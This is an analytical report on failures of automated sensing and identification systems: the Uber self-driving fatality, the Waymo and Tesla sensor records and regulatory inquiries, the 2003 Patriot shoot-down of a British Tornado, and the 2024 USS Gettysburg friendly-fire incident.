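Physical tests give the simulation some independent support. Thatcham Research in Britain drove the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, in a test meant to replicate the crash. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. European safety testers found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. However, Petersson reports that studies of real accidents show only a limited benefit from such systems, and that they perform worse in tests with more realistic traffic, lighting and weather. The NTSB concluded only that City Safety might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

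### The operator as the last safeguard

With City Safety off and emergency braking restricted, the car depended on the operator in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards where she had put it 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

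The operator's attention was not independent of the automation. People monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails, a tendency known as automation complacency, so making a driving system more reliable can weaken its human backup. The operator had already completed this route 73 times in automated mode.

Until about five months before the crash, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, although Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the videos.

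### What the board concluded and what Uber changed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

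Visual Expert criticises the board for leaving the software's errors out of its list of causes. The board did address them in its findings, where it said that Uber had failed to manage the risk from the system's limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The board concentrated on the organisation because it reasoned that software under development will make mistakes, so the developer must provide other safeguards. An attentive operator could have prevented the crash even with the faulty software, but a stronger safety culture would have prevented the wrong predictions only if it had led engineers to change the tracker.

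Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family, according to Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, after making changes to both the car and the organisation:

| Before the crash | After the changes |
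|---|---|
| A change of class discarded the track history | The software used all earlier positions |
| Pedestrians had no crossing goal outside crosswalks | Crossing anywhere was a possible goal |
| The software delayed emergency braking and would not brake hard just to soften an impact | The software braked without the delay, even if it could not prevent the collision |
| City Safety was off in automated mode | City Safety stayed on, and Uber's radars used a different frequency |
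| One operator, whom supervisors rarely checked | Two operators, and a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor to inattention |
| No safety department | A separate safety department |

Uber also ran its September 2018 software on a simulation of the crash. It reported that the new software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross and braked early enough to avoid her. Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied. The new version included many changes and recognised her as a pedestrian, so the result doesn't show whether keeping the track history alone would have been enough to avoid her.

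## Waymo's lidar and radar against Tesla's cameras alone

Radar and lidar both detected Elaine Herzberg in time, so the Tempe crash does little to show which sensors a self-driving car needs. The two best-known American developers disagree on that question. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis with cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla uses only cameras, both in its driverless taxis and in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a driver-assistance system for private owners, who must watch the road and be ready to take over.

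### The two positions

Waymo's sixth-generation cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. These types of sensor depend on different physical effects, so a condition that blinds one often leaves another working. Low sun, for example, can dazzle a camera but has no effect on radar. Waymo's case for combining sensors is most persuasive for rare conditions, because a good camera system makes few mistakes in ordinary light and most of its remaining failures should occur in glare, fog or darkness.

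Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended using cameras alone in a post that Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reproduces. "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR," he wrote, meaning the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution. Musk has since added that when sensors disagree, the car has to determine which one to rely on.

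There are good arguments for using cameras alone. Signs, lane markings, brake lights and gestures are meant to be seen, so every self-driving car needs excellent vision. A network that can interpret these can also estimate distance by comparing images from several cameras and over time. Lidar or radar might then add little in ordinary conditions, while bringing its own errors, cost and calibration problems.

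The comparison with human drivers shows at most that cameras could be enough to drive about as well as people do, and people also crash in glare and fog. The claim about noise is harder to assess. In theory, an extra sensor can't make decisions worse on average if the software has an accurate estimate of each sensor's current reliability, because it can ignore a useless reading. In practice, the software often lacks that estimate, as Park and colleagues' tests with an obscured camera showed. Radar may well have made Tesla's system worse, but that would reflect how Tesla combined the two sensors and wouldn't show that radar is useless.

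### When radar reports an obstacle that the camera doesn't see

Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway. Its radar receives a strong echo from something stationary 120 metres ahead, but the camera shows an open road. The echo may come from a stopped car hidden by glare. It may also come from a bridge or an overhead sign, because a simple radar measures height poorly. The car needs about 67 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², so the software has less than two seconds to decide whether to brake.

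Suppose harmless objects cause 20 such echoes for every one from a real obstacle. The camera misses 1% of the obstacles in good light and 80% in glare. In either case, it mistakes 1% of the harmless objects for obstacles. The table shows the results for 100 real obstacles and 2,000 harmless echoes in each kind of light.

| Rule | Missed in good light | Missed in glare | Needless braking in good light | Needless braking in glare |
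|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the radar | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Believe the camera | 1 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Believe the radar only in glare | 1 | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |

If the car always followed the radar, it would brake at bridges and risk being hit from behind. Always following the camera would make the radar useless in the very conditions where engineers would want it. The third rule is better than either because glare is rare, but it works only if the car can detect when glare is blinding its camera.

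The car can also slow down gently instead of choosing between hard braking and none. Before the software considers the camera, the odds of a real obstacle are 1:20. If the camera sees no obstacle, the odds fall to about 1:2,000 in good light, but only to about 1:25 in glare. At 1:25, slowing down is worthwhile if a collision would be more than 25 times as harmful as slowing for nothing. A collision is easily that much worse than needless gentle braking, which also gives the sensors time to collect more evidence. A lidar, or a radar that measures height, could resolve many of these conflicts by showing that the object is a bridge.

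Removing the radar has the same effect as the second rule, because the car then always relies on the camera. Tesla no longer has to resolve conflicts between the two sensors, but it also loses a warning of camera failure. When a camera shows an open road where radar is tracking a vehicle, the camera has probably stopped working properly.

### Needless braking after Tesla dropped radar

Complaints about sudden slowing increased after Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). Drivers described their cars losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with nothing in front of them. The increase suggests that radar was not the main cause of false alarms. But complaints also rose after Tesla announced a recall over such braking, so publicity may explain part of the increase.

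Tesla then reduced unexpected braking without bringing radar back. After software updates, reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed its inquiry into 695,000 vehicles on 2 July 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the low demonstrated hazard was one reason.

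This supports Tesla's claim that needless braking can be made rare in a camera system. It doesn't show how many real obstacles the system misses, and software can reduce false alarms just by requiring stronger evidence before it brakes.

### The regulator's inquiry into reduced visibility

When Tesla dropped radar, it introduced software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating this software in October 2024, after four crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine by March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, such as glare or dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash.

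NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar might have helped in some of these crashes because it detects moving vehicles most easily, but NHTSA doesn't claim this or specify in its summary whether the vehicles ahead were moving.

The warning software presumably depends on the same cameras whose failure it has to detect. If so, glare can disable the cameras and the warning together, leaving the driver, who is the last safeguard, unaware of the need to intervene.

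Tesla began developing an improved version on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It has also announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it claims prevents the cameras from losing vision in glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars.

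That month NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, its highest level of investigation, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It is also examining six more recent incidents, according to the document that opened the new stage (NHTSA, 2026). In July it sent Tesla 24 requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requires Tesla to hand over everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The title alone doesn't show what the engineers tested or concluded.

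NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Another question is whether changes that reduced needless braking in poor visibility made the software miss more real hazards. Tesla got an extension to 23 September to finish answering that question. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the inquiry as still under way.

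### Tesla's driverless service

FSD crashes happen in cars with a driver, so Tesla's driverless service would be a fairer comparison with Waymo's, but there is much less evidence about it. The service began in Texas in 2025, at first with a Tesla employee in each car, and by September 2026 its Model Y taxis ran in parts of Texas and Florida. Early videos showed cars braking suddenly and one driving in an opposing lane.

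Tesla introduced the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) found 45 registered in Texas. The federal inquiry that opened the day after the launch concerns whether Tesla properly certified the design under existing vehicle standards, so it is not evidence about the cameras. Speakers at the launch claimed the Cybercab is safer than a human driver. To check this, outsiders would need its unsupervised mileage and a full count of its crashes.

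### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published a much more detailed comparison. Electrek (2026) cites a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, who found significantly lower crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver than for people. They compared Waymo's rates of crashes that caused any reported injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury with estimates for human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates.

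The company's newer figures are similar. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). An outside analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, but a falling rate doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers.

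The 56.7 million miles are enough to compare injuries but not deaths. American traffic has roughly one death per 80 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one from human drivers over that distance, and even a record of no deaths would be little evidence of greater safety.

A lower injury rate also doesn't prove that lidar is necessary. Waymo's cars avoid the risk of a driver who is drunk, looking at a phone or asleep, and they would keep that advantage with different sensors.

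### What Waymo's recalls show about lidar

Waymo's recalls reveal more about the sensors, because some of them show which part of the system failed. Since Waymo owns its cars, a recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where the cars may drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Stage at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Classification: software underrated the danger of the pole |
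| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | Sensing or classification |
| December 2025 | about 3,000 | Passed stopped school buses | Classification or planning |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Entered a flooded road | Planning |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Planning, classification or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes again | Not established |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Didn't stay stopped for police hand signals | Classification or planning |

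In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a utility pole at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. The software had given the pole too low a score for the damage a collision would cause. Waymo corrected the score and added the alley's hard road edge to its map. The software has to detect an object before it can score it, so another sensor would probably not have prevented this collision.

Collisions with gates and chains are the most likely to be sensing failures. A chain is so thin that few laser pulses hit it, and it can be hard to see against the road behind it. But it's impossible to tell from the collisions alone whether the sensors missed the barriers or the software discounted what they detected. NHTSA had opened a wider inquiry in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and other unexpected behaviour. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that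 NHTSA closed the inquiry after Waymo updated its software.

The flood case is the clearest example of a planning failure in a car whose sensors and classification had worked. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio drove into a flooded lane on a road with a 40 mph limit. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports NHTSA's account that the software recognised the hazard and slowed the car but still let it enter the water.

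The cause of the freeway failures is less clear. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into lanes closed for construction at least 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco area. Seven of the cars drove between the cones. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Lidar can locate each cone accurately, but the software also has to recognise that a row of cones closes the lane.

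Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars entered closed lanes 11 more times, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nobody was hurt. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere. At the end of the month, it still had no final remedy to keep its cars out of closed lanes.

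Only a camera can see that a school bus's red lights are flashing. A lidar may detect a police officer's raised arm, but the software must still interpret the gesture as an order for the car to stay where it is.

Different sensors can also share a blind spot because they are on the same car. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. The SUV had blocked the view of both the cameras and the lidar until she emerged. Waymo says the car then detected her immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before impact.

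### Why the two records don't isolate the sensors

The difference between Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates doesn't isolate the effect of lidar, because the companies also differ in where and how their cars drive. Waymo chooses where and when its cars operate. In November 2026 it served 15 metropolitan areas, and before the ban it used freeways in only five. It relies on detailed maps, and after the San Antonio incident it restricted service during intense rain. Its cars therefore drive less in some of the conditions where extra sensors should help most. Tesla's customers can use FSD on far more roads, at higher speeds and in worse weather.

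Supervision affects the figures in both directions. An attentive driver prevents some crashes that FSD would cause, so those mistakes don't appear in the crash record. But supervision can also fail through complacency, as it did in Tempe. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD on. They haven't confirmed that FSD was on, and even if they do, the crash will reflect a failure of supervision as well as of software.

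The companies' reporting differs too. NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes and may have led to undercounting. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) examined crash reports that Tesla had submitted late. Tesla blamed the delays on a data-collection fault that it said it had fixed. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla also withheld its explanation of two fatal crashes in which its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. False alarms or something quite different could have caused those stops.

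The nine low-visibility crashes don't give a crash rate either. In its July letter, NHTSA had to ask Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, and even that wouldn't show how many of the miles were driven in glare or fog. Nine crashes among millions of cars may be few for the distance driven, or the true number may be higher.

### A test that would isolate them

In a better test, engineers would record drives with cameras, lidar and radar, then replay them through two versions of one company's software. They would train one version on all three sensors and the other on cameras alone, so that neither relies on a sensor it lacks. The BEVFusion scores with and without lidar come from a small version of this test, but they don't measure crash risk.

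If the labels came from lidar alone, the test would omit any object that lidar missed. Engineers could instead place vehicles and dummies at known positions, or have people label each scene using all the sensors and later frames, recorded when the car was closer.

The useful cases are the ones where the two versions disagree. Suppose that in 10,000 recorded encounters with other vehicles in glare, the camera-only version misses 60 vehicles that the full version detects, and the full version misses 10 that the camera-only version detects. The 60 measure the benefit that Waymo claims for different sensors, and the 10 measure the harm that Tesla says the extra sensors do. Counting false alarms the same way would show which version brakes needlessly more often.

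A replay can't show how traffic would have reacted if the car had braked, so engineers would also need simulations and track tests. The result would apply mainly to the software they tested. Waymo's system without its lidar might be a poor substitute for the one Tesla has spent years developing for cameras.

Tesla had an unusual opportunity to compare cameras with radar in 2021, when it switched off radar in cars that already had it. Those cars could have recorded radar data while they drove by camera, which would have shown how often each sensor detected something the other missed. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests in reduced visibility from before or after the change, and for any comparisons between versions of the system.

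## The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003

Early in the 2003 Iraq war, the crew of a US Army Patriot battery, which fires guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles, mistook a British Tornado jet for an Iraqi missile. They shot it down over Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. An air-defence crew may have only a minute to decide whether to fire, whereas a car whose radar and camera disagree can often slow down while its sensors collect more evidence. The crew's radar shows where an object is and how it moves, but not whose it is.

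### How IFF works

In an IFF check, an interrogator on the ground or in the air sends a coded radio challenge. The target's transponder replies with a code, which the interrogator compares with the codes it expects. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, explains that IFF has five modes, which can work alone or in parallel. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, an unencrypted code. Mode 4 is encrypted, which makes a friendly reply hard to fake.

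A correct Mode 4 reply is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is ambiguous. A friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken, or the crew may have switched it off. Mismatched codes can also keep the transponder from recognising the challenge or the interrogator from recognising the reply.

### How Patriot classified a track

Patriot's computer also classified each track, the series of radar positions belonging to one object. It relied partly on the flight profile, which is how the object's height, speed and course changed. One class was the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so flies straight at the radar tracking it.

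The computer's criteria for this class were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. Broad criteria make the system less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile, but they also fit more aircraft. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal (2004) that many coalition aircraft could have met the broad criteria.

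### The engagement

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 transponder before the engines started and found that it worked. On the way back, the aircrew noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the pilot had just begun to descend towards the base at the published speed and height.

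The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to FlightGlobal, their battery had successfully engaged one the day before, and they were now monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Tornado's descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the radar display showed a symbol for one coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

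The crew had followed their rules of engagement, which the inquiry board criticised as too weak to protect a friendly aircraft from this mistake. The board also found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained and the Ministry of Defence considers them fully trained, which may both be true. The board criticised their training for concentrating on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms.

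### Why the separate checks failed together

Several checks could have prevented the shoot-down, and the inquiry found a reason why each did not:

| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Flight profile | The criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet |
| Mode 4 IFF | The Tornado's transponder did not answer, probably because its power supply had failed |
| Mode 1 IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes |
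| Information from battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| The Tornado crew's own monitoring | The cockpit could fail to show some IFF power failures |
| Published flight routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| The Patriot crew's judgement | Their training taught them to engage early and trust the system |

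These checks were less independent than they appear. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This deprived the crew of a wider picture of the airspace, and the inquiry board thought it might also have made the Mode 1 codes harder to get. One late shipment may therefore have disabled two checks. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that Mode 4 was the battery's only remaining means of identifying a friendly aircraft.

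The inquiry board concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. But their absence may have made little difference on this flight. If the power failure silenced the whole transponder, the Tornado wouldn't have answered a Mode 1 challenge either. Mode 1 was a backup only for faults confined to Mode 4.

The flight-profile and IFF checks also overlapped, because the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile. An operator who saw the missile symbol and then noted that the target hadn't replied could easily have counted the same evidence twice. The operators' judgement also depended heavily on that symbol, because they had no other picture of the airspace to compare it with.

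A British missile unit regularly tested the IFF transponders of departing aircraft and recorded no fault on the Tornado, ZG710. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. The lack of a recorded fault was ambiguous, like the lack of a reply, because it didn't show that anyone had received a correct answer.

### How much a missing reply should count

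An invented example shows how to weigh a missing reply. Suppose that 40,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles come within range of Patriot batteries during a war. The missiles never answer an IFF challenge. One friendly aircraft in 100 doesn't answer either, because its transponder has failed unnoticed. The flight profile fits nine of the ten missiles and 5% of the friendly aircraft, whether or not their transponders work.

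| Evidence | Friendly aircraft | Enemy missiles | Probability of a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40,000 | 10 | 0.025% |
| No IFF reply | 400 | 10 | 2.4% |
| No IFF reply and a matching flight profile | 20 | 9 | 31% |

A missing reply is 100 times as probable from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. This likelihood ratio of 100 raises the odds of a missile from 1:4,000 to only 1:40. The flight profile has a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises the odds to 9:20. More than two-thirds of the tracks that meet both conditions are therefore friendly.

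An operator who assumes that transponders fail only once in 10,000 flights would expect 0.2 friendly aircraft to meet both conditions, instead of 20. The operator would then calculate a 98% probability of a missile from the same evidence.

The calculation shows that another source of identification would be valuable, as would a few more seconds of tracking if the crew has time. It doesn't prove that the crew should hold their fire, because a 31% chance of an incoming missile is still a serious danger.

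### The other Patriot incidents of the war

On 25 March, a Patriot battery targeted a US Air Force F-16, and the jet fired on the battery's radar. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the Americans in the air mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. Each side had therefore misidentified the other. On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, named in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* as Lieutenant Nathan White.

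The Defense Science Board says the system classified one of the two destroyed aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Since the Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. Tightening only the criteria for anti-radiation missiles would therefore not have prevented both losses.

Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, which the Board put at 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The roughly 60 deployed Patriot units therefore had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even if a unit made a fatal mistake on only one in a million of these chances, two million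 chances would produce two losses on average.

The Board said Mode 4 "performed very poorly", but its public summary gives no failure rate. The Pentagon already had evidence from training exercises that friendly aircraft often failed this check, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. This evidence makes it harder to justify an operator treating a missing reply as a sign that an aircraft is hostile.

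The Board also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships could not reliably exchange data or confirm that they were tracking the same object. The missing communications equipment was therefore only one reason the battery that shot down the Tornado was isolated. A full connection to headquarters would have helped, but headquarters didn't have a complete picture either.

The Board's other main criticism was that Patriot worked largely automatically and its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, which leave little time for thought, but was much less suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The displays matter because an operator who sees only the computer's classification has little basis for overruling it.

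### Changes after the losses

The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to work for every kind of IFF failure, since the procedures for flying without IFF were useless to a crew who didn't know theirs had failed. In May 2004, the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out these and the inquiry's other recommendations. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF would also fit newer IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007.

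In the invented example, suppose the check after take-off finds nine in ten failed transponders. The number of friendly aircraft that don't reply falls from 400 to 40, and the number that also match the flight profile falls from 20 to two. The probability that a track which doesn't reply and matches the profile is a missile rises from 31% to 82%. Tightening the flight-profile criteria so that they match only 0.5% of friendly aircraft would have the same effect, provided they still match nine of the ten missiles. With both changes, the expected number of friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles falls to 0.2.

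The US Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, improving the exchange of data and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor lets a battery crew recognise a friendly aircraft without relying on its transponder. But planners still have to tell the batteries where the corridor is, and poor communication was one of the causes of the Tornado's loss.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

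The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets the American rules for weapons that select targets automatically. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to be targets of US military operations. The definition includes unacceptable collateral damage. Shooting down an allied aircraft after mistaking it for a missile appears to fit the definition.

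The directive requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to such engagements. Weapons must undergo realistic tests, including tests against an enemy's countermeasures. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Displays must be easy for trained operators to understand and show the system's status clearly. The armed services must train operators in the system's limitations and watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests. That last requirement would apply to a system designed for heavy missile attacks but used among thousands of friendly flights.

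The directive requires an acceptable level of risk that still allows the mission to succeed. It does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. It sets no numerical limit, but makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum standards for risk and reliability. It also does not require a second, independent source of identification.

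Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships from urgent or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment rather than people. It also exempts weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. A Patriot battery could fall under either exemption, depending on its mode. The rules on testing, training and displays would still apply. The directive was in force in 2024, when the crew of the USS Gettysburg mistook American jets for missiles.

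The directive requires that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define that phrase, as the Arms Control Association notes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

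American military doctrine is also moving towards more automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on revised targeting principles, approved in April 2026, under which AI would initiate actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. The Patriot crew also made the final decision to fire on the Tornado, but they based it on the computer's identification.

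## USS Gettysburg and the American jets it took for missiles in 2024

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no contact with other units, but the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake as part of a group of ships and aircraft that constantly exchange data. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornet jets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel group in Yemen. The cruiser shot down one jet, whose two crew members ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other.

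Fortune (2024) reported that it was unclear how the cruiser could have made this mistake, because the ships in such a group stay linked by radar and radio. The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found that several of those links were unreliable and that the people on watch didn't know it, which explains much of the mistake.

### What should have identified the jets

Gettysburg directed air defence for the Truman's strike group (the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts). The cruiser's crew had six main ways of telling the group's own jets from missiles. The table shows the condition of each that night, based on accounts of the investigation in Marine Corps Times and in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

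| Source | What it supplies | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply from a friendly aircraft | Intermittent faults |
| Link 16, a military data network | Position and identity, which each aircraft transmits automatically | Repeated losses, one lasting about three hours |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) | Tracks that combine radar data from several ships and aircraft | IFF data did not always match the shared tracks |
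| The cruiser's SPY-1 radar | Position and movement | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed |
| The E-2D, a radar aircraft | Position and movement, measured from above | Radar trouble |
| The flight plan | Which aircraft to expect | The crew believed that every jet had landed |

These sources are less independent than the list suggests. The radars could not identify the aircraft they tracked, so the crew needed IFF, Link 16 or the flight plan to do that. The electronic sources also feed into Aegis, the combat system that combines a warship's sensor data and controls its weapons. One team in the combat information center then interprets the results. A fault in Aegis or a false belief among the team can therefore affect several sources at once.

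Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, claims in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that a fault in one Aegis program sometimes delayed IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and messages identifying aircraft by their radar emissions. He also claims that CEC was not working and would otherwise have identified the jet. Eyer wrote in early 2025, before the Navy released its findings, and relied on people he does not name. The Navy later confirmed a software problem that affected IFF on many ships, which supports part of his account but not the claim that one program delayed all three kinds of message.

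### The hours before the shooting

Accounts differ on when the cruiser fired. Marine Corps Times puts both missile launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Zulu time (UTC) on 21 December. Yemen is three hours ahead, so the local time was about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December. This agrees with a US Central Command statement, quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, that the jet was lost in the early morning of 22 December. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* gives 11:25 p.m. as the local time, which would put the shooting on the wrong day.

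The cruiser and the carrier had little recent practice working together. According to TWZ, Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and it returned to the Red Sea three days before the shooting. It took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen. The air-defence commander never fully approved the air wing's plan for defending the group, and some units did not get a copy.

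The Houthis retaliated sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official saying the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, with reports of more drones in the air. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group, so the original flight plan no longer showed what each aircraft was doing. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to raise concerns.

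Link 16 failed about an hour after the strike aircraft launched. If Marine Corps Times uses Zulu time throughout, this outage lasted from about 9 p.m. to just after midnight, local time, and ended more than two hours before the cruiser fired. In that case, it cannot by itself explain why the crew did not recognise the jets. The investigation also found other losses of Link 16 in the preceding hours and days, and a problem with position reports.

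Because of the IFF faults, the display sometimes showed old data or left out replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted mode. The system also sometimes failed to match a reply to the right track. That fault can be as harmful as a dead transponder, because the crew sees an unidentified object even though the aircraft replied correctly.

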